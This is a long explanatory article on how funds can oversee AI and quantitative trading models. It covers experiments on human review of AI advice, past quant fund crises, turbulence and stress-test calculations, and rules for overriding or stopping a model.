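Yang and colleagues tested whether professionals improve an AI's advice on whether a customer should invest in a personal loan. The professionals were 27 experienced bankers from two branches of a large German savings bank. The AI, a neural network trained on about a million past loans, predicted defaults with 73% accuracy.

Each banker judged ten loans alone and then again after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation to invest or not, so that the bankers would have to think. They drew one of the banker's recommendations from each round and paid €10 for each one that was correct. A fund could copy the withholding step by showing a reviewer the facts and the estimated risk of a trade before it shows her the order.

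The bankers moved towards the AI but kept some of their own judgment, and their final advice matched the AI's recommendation in 70% of cases. Their advice was three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. This is fair, but the results also imply that the bankers did not improve it. A three-point loss across all cases means they were right in about 45% of the roughly 80 cases where they departed from the AI.

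The study is small, and the bankers had only the same seven facts about each loan as the AI. They also worked fast, taking about half a minute for each judgment and about ten minutes in total. Unlike those bankers, a portfolio manager who knows that the pump maker has just announced a merger has information to add.

In the second half of the experiment, 130 of the bank's customers received the advice and decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, with a chance of receiving the real payoff. For four loans, the AI and the bankers gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when they heard that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68% when they heard that it came from the AI alone. A follow-up experiment suggested that a human adviser increased their emotional trust but didn't make them think the advice was better.

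In this study the extra trust made customers better off, because the advice was mostly sound. But a fund that tells its clients a person reviews every trade is likely to gain their trust whether or not the review catches anything. Clients can't tell a careful review from a quick signature, so they need to ask for the record of the reviewer's disagreements with the AI.

### What a written rationale does to the reviewer

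In most experiments, attaching a rationale to each recommendation made little difference, or made people follow the recommendation more without judging it better. A rationale might still give reviewers something to check, even if it misstates how the model reached its forecast.

In the MIT Solve experiment, one group of evaluators saw only GPT-4's verdicts, and another also saw its reasons. The first group agreed with the verdicts 73% of the time and the second 75%. But when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a subjective criterion, such as whether its quality justified a judge's time, evaluators who could read the reasons followed it 12 percentage points more often. GPT-4 wrote equally confident explanations about facts and matters of taste, but they were more persuasive on taste, where evaluators had nothing to check them against.

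A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions. Evaluators with either kind of AI help made better decisions than those without, but verdicts with rationales brought no improvement over verdicts alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in the newest version, verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with rationales did not, because evaluators who saw rationales wrongly rejected more good entries. An entry counted as good if a separate panel of experts would have passed it, so the experiment measures agreement with other people's judgment and cannot show which entries would have succeeded.

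In the first version, evaluators who clicked around more in an entry were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it rejected the entry on a factual criterion, such as whether a prototype existed, especially if they had been given its reasons. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a rationale helps reviewers who treat it as a list of claims to check.

Choi and colleagues tested rationales on 400 members of the public, all employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their workplace pensions. Each divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could then revise the choice. Each person's bonus depended on how the final portfolio performed in a simulation. The researchers randomly gave each person either the risky GPT-4 Turbo portfolio or the cautious GPT-4o one, and half of each group also read a short rationale.

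Pass-through is the share of the difference between the two recommendations that appeared in people's final portfolios. The risky recommendation put 40 percentage points more into high-risk products than the cautious one, and people who received it ended up with 13.7 points more in those products. Across all eleven products, pass-through was 37%. The recommendations changed how much risk people took but had no detectable effect on their portfolios' Sharpe ratios.

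Pass-through was 32% without a rationale and 41% with one, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18). The experiment can't rule out an effect of rationales, though, because its margin of error includes a rise in pass-through of about 20 percentage points.

Aversion to the advice or overconfidence also limited how far people followed it. About a fifth did not change their portfolios. Among the rest, 95% moved towards the recommendation, by about half the distance on average. Afterwards, 27% said their original portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%.

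A field trial at a French robo-adviser, an online service that recommends portfolios by algorithm, also found no gain from explanations. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, randomly showed some of its clients, all members of the public, charts explaining their recommended level of risk. These clients accepted the recommendation no more often than those who saw the ordinary screen. First-time users and people on phones accepted it more often, whether or not they saw the charts. Clients were not randomly assigned to these groups, but the difference suggests that haste or inexperience may matter more than explanation.

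Other experiments, on tasks outside investing, had mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made participants rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change their accuracy, however persuasive the text. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small benefit: the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher with an explanation, an improvement of two to four percentage points in accuracy. According to the paper, this does not show that explanations helped participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. If most advice is right, people who follow it more often will make more correct decisions even if they can't tell when it is wrong.

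Reviewers may also avoid explanations that could reveal an AI's bias. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions of default. Some explanations revealed that the AI marked down women or non-White borrowers. Participants who saw this were more likely to overrule the AI, even where its recommendation would have been most profitable. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics.

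A portfolio manager whose bonus depends on the fund's returns has a similar reason not to ask why a profitable model works. If explanations are optional, she may skip them when she suspects an awkward answer. In a second experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these added to their private information and would have improved their decisions. The fund should therefore decide in advance which orders require a review of the model's attributions, and assign that review to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the trade.

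### Does expert judgment still add information?

AI systems now forecast many events about as well as the best people. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a contest on questions from May to August 2026, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). The gap had been similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reached much the same conclusion about superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

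Equal accuracy doesn't make the people redundant. Two forecasters can be equally good and make different mistakes, and then a combination of their forecasts beats either one. For two forecasts of share returns, the best possible combination has a correlation with returns of

√[(a² + b² − 2rab) ÷ (1 − r²)]

Here a is the model's own correlation with returns, b is the analyst's, and r is the correlation between the two sets of forecasts. With a model at 0.04, this gives:

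| Correlation between analyst and model | Analyst half as accurate (0.02) | Analyst as accurate (0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045 | 0.057 |
| 0.25 | 0.041 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.046 |

An analyst who is half as accurate as the model can still improve its forecasts by about 12% if her errors and insights are independent of the model's. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, they add nothing, and a simple average of the two would score 0.035, which is worse than the model alone.

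This is the strongest reason for analysts to write down their own view before seeing the model's forecast. Each time an analyst moves her forecast towards the model's, r rises and her contribution shrinks, even if her own forecasts become more accurate. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Fügener and others in which people came to rely so heavily on AI that their skills no longer complemented the AI's.

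Some evidence suggests that professional investors' unusual decisions are the valuable ones. In *Mimicking Finance*, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026) studied actively managed US share funds from 1990 to 2023. They trained a model to predict whether a fund's manager would buy, sell or hold each share in the next quarter, using the fund's past trading and data on the fund, company and market. It was right 71% of the time. Managers were harder to predict when they owned more of their own fund, and easier when they had been in the job longer.

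The least predictable managers then beat the most predictable by 0.79% over four quarters. Shares in which managers' trades were hardest to predict outperformed those in which they were easiest to predict by 4.24% a year, and adjusting for known kinds of risk hardly changed the gap. Cohen told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the trades the model can't predict "are where genuine alpha lives". Alpha is return beyond what a portfolio's risks would explain.

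The study's comparison of predictable with unpredictable managers and shares is evidence, but not proof, that the managers' excess returns come from the 29% of trades the model got wrong. Unpredictable trading was more common in growth companies, companies with high research spending and those with large profit surprises, so some of the difference in returns may reflect the kind of company rather than the manager's insight. The model also predicts what a manager will do, not how well the trade will perform, so a predictable trade could still be a good one. These trades also don't show how the managers would have performed if they had seen an AI forecast.

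The fund can apply the same method to its own staff. Once it has recorded a few hundred cases where the portfolio manager departed from the ranking model, a validator can train a simple model to predict them. If she nearly always cuts companies with high debt, the developers can test that rule and add it to the ranking model if it works. The decisions this simple model can't predict, such as the one based on her knowledge of the cancelled contract, are the ones that need a person. Some of her predictable decisions will be habits that lose money, and she will have to accept a written record of them.

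### When agents do the work in between

These reviews assume that a recommendation rests on a few documents. Agents can take dozens of steps to get from the evidence to a recommendation, and reviewers don't get more time to check them. Ang and colleagues estimate that an analyst can cover ten to 20 companies in depth. They present their 44-agent system as a way around such limits because it does in minutes what takes teams of specialists days or weeks, but someone still has to read what the agents produce.

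In that system, one agent first judges the state of the economy. Others write a forecast and a memo for each of 18 asset classes, and 21 more each propose a portfolio. The agents criticise and vote on the proposals, and a final agent writes a memo for the board. Ang and colleagues count these written justifications as an advantage for later review, but they help only if someone reads them. At 15 minutes each, checking just the 18 asset-class memos and 21 proposals would take nearly ten hours, so a busy investment committee is likely to read only the board memo.

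Early mistakes are hardest to find in the board memo. If the first agent wrongly decides that the economy is heading for recession, every asset-class agent uses that judgment as an input. The 21 proposals may disagree about method and still share the error, so the votes will compare methods when the mistake is in the shared input. Small error rates also compound. If each of 44 steps is right 99% of the time and the result depends on all of them, the whole chain is right only 64% of the time. Real chains may do better, because some errors don't matter and later agents catch others, but the memo will be worded just as confidently whether or not the result is right.

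Long chains also encourage the inattention that Dell'Acqua found among recruiters. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* applies that experiment to agents that complete multi-step work by themselves. A person who approves only the last step has little to do and no reason to expect a problem.

A reviewer with two hours should start where a mistake would affect the most later work. In this system, that means checking the judgment about the economy before any agent uses it. She can then pick one asset-class memo at random and trace each number back to the original data. This finds only a fraction of the errors, but it gives a fair estimate of how common they are, which skimming all 39 documents does not. Tracing the numbers requires each agent to save its inputs as well as the text it wrote.

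The fund can also test the portfolio manager who reviews the notes. A colleague occasionally inserts a false fact into a research note, such as a profit figure from the wrong year, and blocks the trade if she approves it. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of fake weapons. If the manager catches a smaller share of these errors when the agents send her 30 notes an evening instead of ten, 30 is more than she can review properly.

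## Recognising market conditions the model has not seen

Sometimes the whole market behaves in a way that does not appear in the model's training data. Checking ten orders closely then helps little, because every fact about every company may be right. The portfolio manager could confirm each figure on the pump maker and still lose money because another fund has to sell the same share quickly. Funds that trade by model have met such conditions at least four times since 2007.

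### August 2007

On Tuesday 7 August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds began losing money very fast, although the US stock market barely moved that day. These funds balanced purchases against short sales so that a general rise or fall in shares would hardly affect them. By the end of Wednesday, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost more than 30% in a week, and the bank's finance chief described moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row.

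Hedge funds don't publish their trades, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple rule. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The rule lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday, a total of 6.85%, or 7.6 times the usual three-day standard deviation. On Friday it gained 5.92%, which left it down only 0.43% for the week.

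Such a quick reversal suggests that prices had moved because someone was selling, not because the companies' prospects had changed. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund sold its portfolio in a rush, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their positions, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo call the explanation tentative because they had no access to trading records.

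An overseer could have seen the risk growing, but not when the losses would come. The rule's average daily gain, before costs, had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.15% in 2006. Meanwhile, more money had gone into such strategies, and funds had borrowed more to keep their returns up. In a second paper under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) found that portfolios of cheap shares, by three different measures, had declined steadily through July, in the weeks before the losses, which they take as a sign that the selling had already begun. But they admit that the decline looked unremarkable at the time. Goldman's asset managers concluded that there had been no obvious warning.

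### March 2020

The S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 34% between 19 February and 23 March 2020, including 12% on 16 March alone. Overseers had warning, because governments were closing cities and US shares had already lost 11% in the last week of February. A model trained on two or three decades of prices and company accounts had no example in its data of a government ordering people to stay at home. A portfolio manager who read the newspaper knew that airlines would soon have hardly any passengers, but the model's data still showed only last quarter's profits.

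Knowing this didn't tell her what to do with the whole portfolio. The index rose more than 9% on 24 March, while the news about the virus was still getting worse. If she had switched the model off in mid-March, she would have had to decide when to restart it, with no better guide than the model had.

### China in February 2024

Many Chinese quantitative funds promise to beat a particular share index. By late 2023 a number of them had improved their results by adding companies smaller than those in the index, which were doing better. NDTV Profit's *Quant Models Went Haywire As Chinese Stocks Crashed And Rallied*, a Bloomberg report, describes the chain of selling that followed when small companies' shares began to fall. Some clients withdrew money, so funds sold. Prices then reached the level at which popular derivatives called snowballs start to lose money, and brokers sold index futures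 in response. That made hedging more expensive for market-neutral funds, some of which had borrowed heavily, and they sold too.

State-led funds then bought into funds that track the main indexes, and regulators restricted the lending of shares, which drove up the price of shares that some managers had sold short. Over the two weeks to 8 February, the largest quantitative managers lagged the CSI 500 index, which their funds were supposed to beat, by 12 percentage points on average. In the second of those weeks the index rose almost 13%, and only 11% of mainland shares outperformed it. High-Flyer, one of the best-known managers, often held more than 2,000 different companies' shares in a fund, so it was almost bound to fall behind the index.

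A risk officer could have measured her fund's tilt towards small companies on any day, since it depends only on the fund's holdings. She could also have guessed that other funds had the same tilt. Li Minghong, who invests in hedge funds for clients, told Bloomberg that people had anticipated this kind of crisis but that he "didn't know it would come so early". But nobody outside the government could have known which rules would change, or on what day.

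### July 2026

Chinese AI shares soared in the first half of 2026 and then collapsed. In the week to 17 July, a High-Flyer fund that aims to beat the CSI 1000 index of small companies lost 15.7% (The Business Times, *DeepSeek founder’s fund slumps 16% as AI rout hits China quants*, 2026). A similar fund at HanTak, a smaller Beijing firm, lost about 16.1%. The index fell more than 12%, so less than four points of High-Flyer's loss came from its model. Over July as a whole, Chinese quantitative funds that only buy shares lost 17% on average, and just 4% of more than 1,300 products made money (Zaobao, *中国量化基金7月重挫 梁文锋旗下基金跌逾20%*).

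HanTak told its investors that several factors had fallen together. A factor is a characteristic that many shares have in common, such as having risen lately (momentum) or being easy to trade (liquidity). Its return is what an investor would earn by buying the shares with the most of it and shorting those with the least. Momentum, liquidity and short-term reversal had usually offset one another, so a fund that bet on all three seemed well diversified. In July, when market volatility was already about 50% higher than in 2025, all three fell at once.

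李 (2026), in *7月量化私募大回撤，幻方多只产品年内收益转负！*, quotes a manager who says that risk depends on the size of a bet multiplied by how much the factor moves, and that the volatility of the momentum factor had risen several times over. He rejects the explanation that funds had simply bought too many technology shares. A risk officer who checked only the size of the bets would have seen no change.

This episode gave the most warning of the four. Chinese quantitative funds had beaten their indexes by only 3.5% on average in the first half of the year, over ten points less than a year before. HanTak dated the reversal to 29 June, nearly three weeks before the end of the worst week of the reversal. CNA (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs note of 8 July that described hedge funds caught in crowded trades, positions that many of them held at once. But crowded trades often falter without collapsing, and High-Flyer's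 fund had beaten its index by 24 points a year for almost eight years. That record would have made it hard for an overseer to argue for selling.

### Machine learning and simpler models

High-Flyer is the clearest case of machine learning in these episodes. It has said that it began trading with deep-learning models in 2016. Reports describe HanTak, most of the other Chinese firms and the funds that lost money in 2007 only as quantitative, a term that could cover anything from a short formula to a neural network.

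Losses of this kind can occur without machine learning. Khandani and Lo reproduced the pattern of August 2007 with a fixed rule that does not learn from data. The episodes are therefore good evidence about what happens when many funds hold similar shares, but weak evidence about whether machine learning makes the losses worse.

### Measuring an unusual day

HanTak's problem would not show up in a check that looks at each factor separately. In 2010 the researchers Mark Kritzman and Yuanzhen Li proposed an index of market turbulence that looks at them together. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which an Indian statistician had devised in the 1920s to compare human skulls:

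d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of today's factor returns, μ holds their usual averages, and Σ is a table of their usual variances and covariances. The result is strictly the square of the distance, though people often call it the distance. With two factors, each measured in its own standard deviations from average (z₁ and z₂) and with a usual correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

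Suppose momentum and short-term reversal usually have a correlation of −0.5, and today each falls by two standard deviations. The squared Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how unusual the combination is, equals (4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 0.75 = 16. If factor returns follow a bell curve, this distance exceeds 13.8 on only 0.1% of days. Yet each factor on its own moves by two standard deviations or more on about 11 days a year.

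| Today's moves, in standard deviations | Usual correlation | Distance | Share of days with a distance at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One falls by 2, the other rises by 2 | −0.5 | 5.3 | 7% |
| Both fall by 2 | 0 | 8 | 1.8% |
| Both fall by 2 | −0.5 | 16 | 0.03% |

The fictional fund's loss shows why the distance is so large. Suppose all the fund's risk comes from equal bets on these two factors, each with a daily standard deviation of 0.63% of the fund's value. Because the bets tend to offset each other, the whole fund's daily standard deviation is also 0.63%. When both factors fall by two standard deviations, the fund loses 2.5%, or $25 million. That is four times the fund's daily standard deviation, and four squared is 16.

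This calculation needs the day's returns, so it can flag an event as it happens but cannot forecast it. In August 2007, Khandani and Lo's rule lost 2.2 standard deviations on the Tuesday, too little to raise an alarm set for one day in 1,000. It lost 5.4 on the Wednesday, enough to raise the alarm, but the fund would already have taken the loss. An overseer who closed every position that evening would have avoided Thursday's fall of 2.86% but missed Friday's gain of 5.92%. She could infer from the alarm that the fund's estimate of its own risk, which relies on the usual correlations, was probably wrong that night.

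The index gets less reliable as the number of factors grows. With 50 factors, the 0.1% threshold is 86.7, which should produce a false alarm about once in four years. But if the fund estimates the 50-factor table from one year of daily returns, errors in the table inflate the distance, and a normal market passes the threshold on about 15 days a year. Extreme days in real markets add more false alarms. Five or ten broad factors and several years of data work better, with the threshold set by replaying past markets. The fund should also keep the table from before a crisis, because once July 2026 enters the data, the estimated correlation rises and the next joint fall will look less strange than it should.

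### Why the other checks stay quiet

In all four episodes the prices were correct and the models could run exactly as their developers had written them, so data checks, code reviews and file fingerprints would have found no errors. A fund's own risk report can also look normal, because it doesn't cover the other investors who hold the same shares.

Suppose investors trade $20 million of the pump maker's shares a day, and the fund holds $5 million of them. If it sells no more than a tenth of the daily volume, to avoid pushing the price down, it can sell its whole holding in two and a half days, and the liquidity report will show that figure. But if nine other funds each hold the same amount and all ten sell at once, keeping their combined sales to a tenth of the volume, they need 25 days. In practice the funds don't wait that long, and their faster selling pushes the price down.

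The risk officer can't look up those nine funds. Large US managers have to list their holdings of US shares once a quarter, within 45 days of the quarter's end. News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026) mentions such a filing, dated 14 August 2026, by Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI companies. It listed 26 positions worth about $20 billion at the end of June, but the fund had sold most of its shares by the end of July. An overseer who used the filing to judge crowding in August would have counted shares the fund no longer held.

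Even during a market fall, it can be unclear who is selling. Some investors blamed quantitative funds for the Chinese slump of July 2026. In *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, Wu (2026) reports figures showing that several of the biggest funds were net buyers on some of the weakest days. The figures cover only some firms and come from a fund industry committee, which has an interest in publishing them. But they fit the way many such funds work, because a fund that keeps its exposure constant has to buy after a fall.

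An overseer can only collect indirect signs of crowding. The fee for borrowing a share rises when many funds want to short it. Brokers that serve hedge funds, such as Goldman, send clients summaries of what the funds are buying. The overseer can also compare the fund's daily returns with those of simple, well-known factor portfolios. If the returns move closely together, the fund probably shares its positions with many others, even if its developers say its signals are unique.

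Crowding may also appear as a slow decline in returns. Aldridge and Krawciw describe research by Didisheim and others on a strategy that trades on a language model's reading of the news. Its five-year rolling Sharpe ratio drifted down from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after suitable language models became widely available in 2018. The researchers attribute the drop to other managers trading the same way. In Aldridge and Krawciw's own simulation of two funds that rely on the same public signal, the chance that both lose money at once rises from 39% in calm markets to 79% under stress. They chose the settings to produce those two figures, so the simulation illustrates the effect but is not evidence of its size.

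Regulators can change market rules overnight, and no statistical check can detect a regulation that doesn't exist yet. A back-test on Chinese data from before 2024 assumes that the fund can borrow shares to short them, because this had always been possible. Nothing in the prices of January 2024 indicated that it would become harder in February.

The funds' own trading also changes the patterns they trade on. Khandani and Lo ask the reader to imagine an arbitrary strategy that buys every share whose official identification number is odd and shorts every share whose number is even. If several large funds follow it and one has to sell quickly, all of them lose money, and so does anyone else who happens to hold odd-numbered shares. The danger comes from the strategy's popularity, which is not a property of the companies or of the model.

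A popular strategy can also look safer as it becomes more dangerous. Funds like those of 2007 buy shares that have just fallen and sell shares that have just risen, which smooths prices and lowers measured volatility. Managers then use the lower figure to justify borrowing more. Khandani and Lo point out that an estimate based only on a historical record with no extreme events can't reflect the possibility of one.

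### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

A stress test estimates how much the current portfolio would lose in conditions that someone specifies. The simplest kind replays a past crisis. The risk officer takes the factor returns from, for example, 7 to 9 August 2007, multiplies each by the fund's present exposure to that factor, and adds up the results. This also works for companies that did not exist in 2007, because it uses their characteristics rather than their old prices.

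Replaying a past crisis can only reveal weaknesses that the crisis exposed. Khandani and Lo tested their trading rule on August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse, and found no sign of stress. A validator who used that month as the worst case in 2006 would have approved the strategy, which failed in 2007.

The risk officer can also invent conditions, and an obvious one for the fund is that its two factors stop offsetting each other. Its positions stay the same in every row of this table, and only the assumptions about the market change:

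| Assumption | Fund's yearly volatility | Chance of losing 10% or more in a month |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of −0.5, as usual | 10% | 0.03% |
| Correlation of 0 | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5, and each factor 50% more volatile | 26.0% | 9.1% |

The chances assume that returns follow a bell curve and ignore the fund's expected gain. A 10% monthly loss goes from a once-in-300-years event to one that would happen about once a year if those conditions lasted. The last row is close to what HanTak described.

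In a reverse stress test, the risk officer chooses a loss that the fund could not accept, then looks for the least unusual conditions that would cause it. For the 10% monthly loss, with the usual correlation of −0.5, the least unusual conditions by Mahalanobis distance are a fall of 1.73 standard deviations in each factor. Either factor on its own moves that far in about one month out of 12. Most people would think instead of a fall of 3.5 standard deviations in one factor while the other stayed flat, which would cause the same loss but is more unusual.

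She can now ask a more useful question about what could make two popular factors fall moderately in the same month. One possible cause is a large fund that holds both and has to sell. She can see that this could happen without estimating its probability, and she can ask whether her own fund would survive it.

The search should include events that have no price history. A broker could demand more collateral, clients could withdraw a third of their money in a month, or a regulator could ban short sales, as the SEC did for about 800 financial companies in September 2008. A Chinese fund that had tested the effect of a similar ban in 2023 would have known roughly what losing half its strategy would cost, though not when it would happen.

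Borrowing deserves its own test because it multiplies losses. A fund whose holdings are worth four times its investors' money loses 68% of that money when the holdings fall by 17%. cash.ch's *Asiatischer Hedgefonds bricht wegen KI-Problematik um mehr als 40 Prozent ein* reports that a market-neutral fund run by Jupiter Research Capital, with holdings of two to four times its capital, lost about 43% from the start of July to 24 July 2026, so its holdings must have lost only about 11% to 22%. The fund is linked to the Shanghai manager Minghong, whose own market-neutral strategy was still up 4% for the year on 24 July. Chinese managers typically don't borrow for that kind of product.

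Stress tests cover only the conditions people think of, and committees tend to choose ones that the fund survives. The validator can guard against this by asking someone who doesn't run the fund to propose some of the conditions. She should also treat a result of "no plausible loss above 5%" as a fault in the test.

### Do people cope better than models?

The best-known comparison of human and computer-driven funds finds little difference between them, but it doesn't isolate crises. In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Harvey, Rattray and colleagues sorted more than 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014 by their descriptions. They classed funds that mentioned terms such as "algorithm" or "model" as systematic and the rest as discretionary, meaning that people make the daily decisions. After removing the returns that came from common factors, they found that discretionary share funds earned 1.2% a year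 and systematic ones 1.1%. Relative to risk, the systematic funds did slightly better.

The researchers all had ties to Man Group, which sells systematic funds, but the result is not very favourable to its products. The period includes 1998, 2007 and 2008, but we can learn little about any of those years from an 18-year average. The one hint about crises is that systematic macro funds, which bet on currencies, bonds and whole markets, behaved as though they owned options that pay out when shares move sharply in either direction. Many of these funds follow trends, so they can bet on a long fall continuing. Systematic share funds had no such protection, so this finding doesn't apply to the fictional fund.

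Evidence from March 2020 suggests instead that people coped better than models, but it is thin. Rabener and Rogers, in *Hedge Fund Battle*, compared 28 discretionary and 22 systematic market-neutral share funds. The two groups did about equally well over 2009 to 2020, but the systematic funds fell behind from 2018 and did especially badly in the pandemic. Rabener and Rogers prefer to explain this by the systematic funds' larger holdings of cheap shares, which did badly, rather than by people adapting to lockdowns when models couldn't. Their sample also includes only funds still operating in 2020, which introduces survivorship bias. The gap between two industry indexes, one with much of this bias and one with little, was 4.2% a year, which is large enough to hide most differences between people and machines.

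Quantitative funds' results varied widely in July 2026. Renaissance's Institutional Equities fund gained 9.2%, after losing money over the previous six months. Two Sigma's Absolute Return Enhanced gained 0.6%, and the London firm Qube lost 0.7% in one of its strategies. Chinese quantitative funds lost far more, but so did some funds where people chose the holdings. Asian hedge funds that pick shares by studying companies were down 18.6% on average by 28 July, according to The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026). Situational Awareness, whose managers chose its positions themselves, finished the month down 67%. News Anyway concludes that dislocated markets favour systematic funds, but the losses in China are hard to reconcile with that. How much a fund held in AI shares and small companies, and how much it had borrowed, seem to have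 mattered more than whether a person or a program chose the holdings.

Some Chinese managers argue that people should not override their models. The Straits Times' *China’s quant funds snap back in sign of resilience after rout* describes Mingshi, a Shanghai firm that did not intervene in its model in July. The model bought more technology shares during the panic, and the strategy gained 16.6% in the first week of August. In 2024 another manager, Yanfu, also refused to intervene and reported a rebound within days. Similarly, in August 2007, investors who cut their risk in the middle of the month suffered the most, while many who held on made money over the month.

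This evidence has a strong selection effect, because a firm whose model kept buying as prices fell and never recovered its losses has no reason to write a letter praising that decision. Mingshi's purchases paid off because prices rose again. If technology shares had fallen for another month, the same decision would look reckless. By 7 August, fewer than 8% of Chinese quantitative funds that only buy shares had made back their July losses, compared with 13.5% of all Chinese hedge funds.

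No study has run the same portfolio through a crisis with and without a human overseer, so we don't know how much one helps. March 2020 and February 2024 suggest that an overseer can help by supplying facts missing from the model's data. People had no special ability to predict prices in those episodes, but some knew of something the data left out, such as a lockdown or a new restriction on short selling. On the evening of an alarm, the portfolio manager can write down any such fact and list the shares it affects. If the list has 30 airlines and hotels on it, she has a reason to distrust the model on those 30. If she can't name a fact, she has only the falling prices already in the model's data.

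## Deciding when to override, cut back or stop

A portfolio manager who distrusts the model on 30 airlines and hotels can exclude those 30 shares and let it trade the other 970. Switching the model off is the most drastic of several choices, and the fund should work out in advance what each one costs. Suppose the fund's purchases and short sales together are worth $2 billion, and trading costs 0.1% of the value traded. A sound model earns the fund $80 million a year after costs, while a model with no skill left loses the $20 million a year that the fund spends on trading and borrowing shares.

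| Action | What it costs | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate while the model trades | $80,000 a day if the model is dead | Any overseer |
| Override single positions | The model's forecasts for those shares | Portfolio manager, up to a set number |
| Freeze new trades | Little at first, but the forecasts behind the holdings expire within a month | Data engineer for one night, risk officer for longer |
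| Halve every position | $1 million to trade, then $160,000 a day if the model is sound | Risk officer |
| Switch to a simpler fallback model | The cost of changing the holdings, then about $170,000 a day if the model is sound | Investment committee, with the validator's approval |
| Close every position | $2 million to trade, then $320,000 a day if the model is sound | Risk officer in an emergency, otherwise the committee |

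In a hurry, it is easy to confuse freezing trading with closing positions. The kill switch that MiFID II requires cancels outstanding orders but leaves the fund holding its $2 billion of positions. In a market panic, trading might cost 0.5% instead of 0.1%, so closing every position could cost $10 million.

The right action depends on the suspected cause. If a price file is broken, the engineer should freeze trading until someone repairs it, because a fallback that reads the same file would make the same mistake. If momentum and reversal are falling together because other funds are selling, the risk officer should cut positions, since a fallback that uses the same two factors won't help. The Federal Reserve also mentions overlays, corrections that people apply to a model's output while the developers repair or rebuild the model. For example, the fund could cap all bank shares at half their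 usual weight for a month.

One person should be able to reduce risk, but restoring it should require two people, one of them the validator. Mistakenly pausing the model for a day costs the fund a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas a portfolio manager who can restart it alone may do so to win back losses.

### How much one losing year proves

Suppose the fund has a losing year, meaning that before costs it earns less than Treasury bills. A sound model with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 does this in 16% of years and a dead one in 50%. To judge this model, the validator also needs to know how common dead models are. If 10% of such models were dead beforehand, then out of 1,000 there are 100 dead ones, of which 50 lose money, and 900 sound ones, of which 144 lose money. So 50 of the 194 losing models are dead, or 26%. In general, if p is the chance that the model was already dead,

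chance it is dead after a losing year = 0.5p ÷ [0.5p + 0.16 × (1 − p)]

With a 26% chance that the model is dead, stopping it would be a mistake based on expected profit alone. Running it for another year has an expected profit of 0.74 × $80 million − 0.26 × $20 million, or about $54 million. Expected profit stays above zero until the chance that the model is dead reaches 80%. But the fund would be taking its full risk for a smaller expected reward. If it sets its position size in proportion to expected profit, a common rule, it should cut the position by about a quarter, because expected profit has fallen from $70 million to $54 million.

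The answer depends heavily on p:

| Chance the model was dead beforehand | After one losing year | After two in a row | Size justified after one losing year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 88% |
| 10% | 26% | 52% | 77% |
| 25% | 51% | 77% | 52% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 14% |

The validator should write down her estimate of p when she approves the model, because after a loss everyone's estimate will rise. She can reasonably base it on the firm's own history. If three of the last 30 models it approved turned out to have no skill, 10% is a fair start, and she can raise it if the developers kept no record of their trials.

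A larger loss also makes it more likely that the model has lost its skill. The year's result multiplies the odds of this by e^(0.5 − r), where r is the year's return divided by the volatility. If the chance was 10% before the year began, a loss of 1% raises it to 17%, a loss of 10% to 33%, and a loss of 20% to 58%. But a model with no skill loses 20% or more in only about one year in 44, so after a loss that large the validator should suspect a coding error, a hidden bet or other funds' selling before a simple lack of skill.

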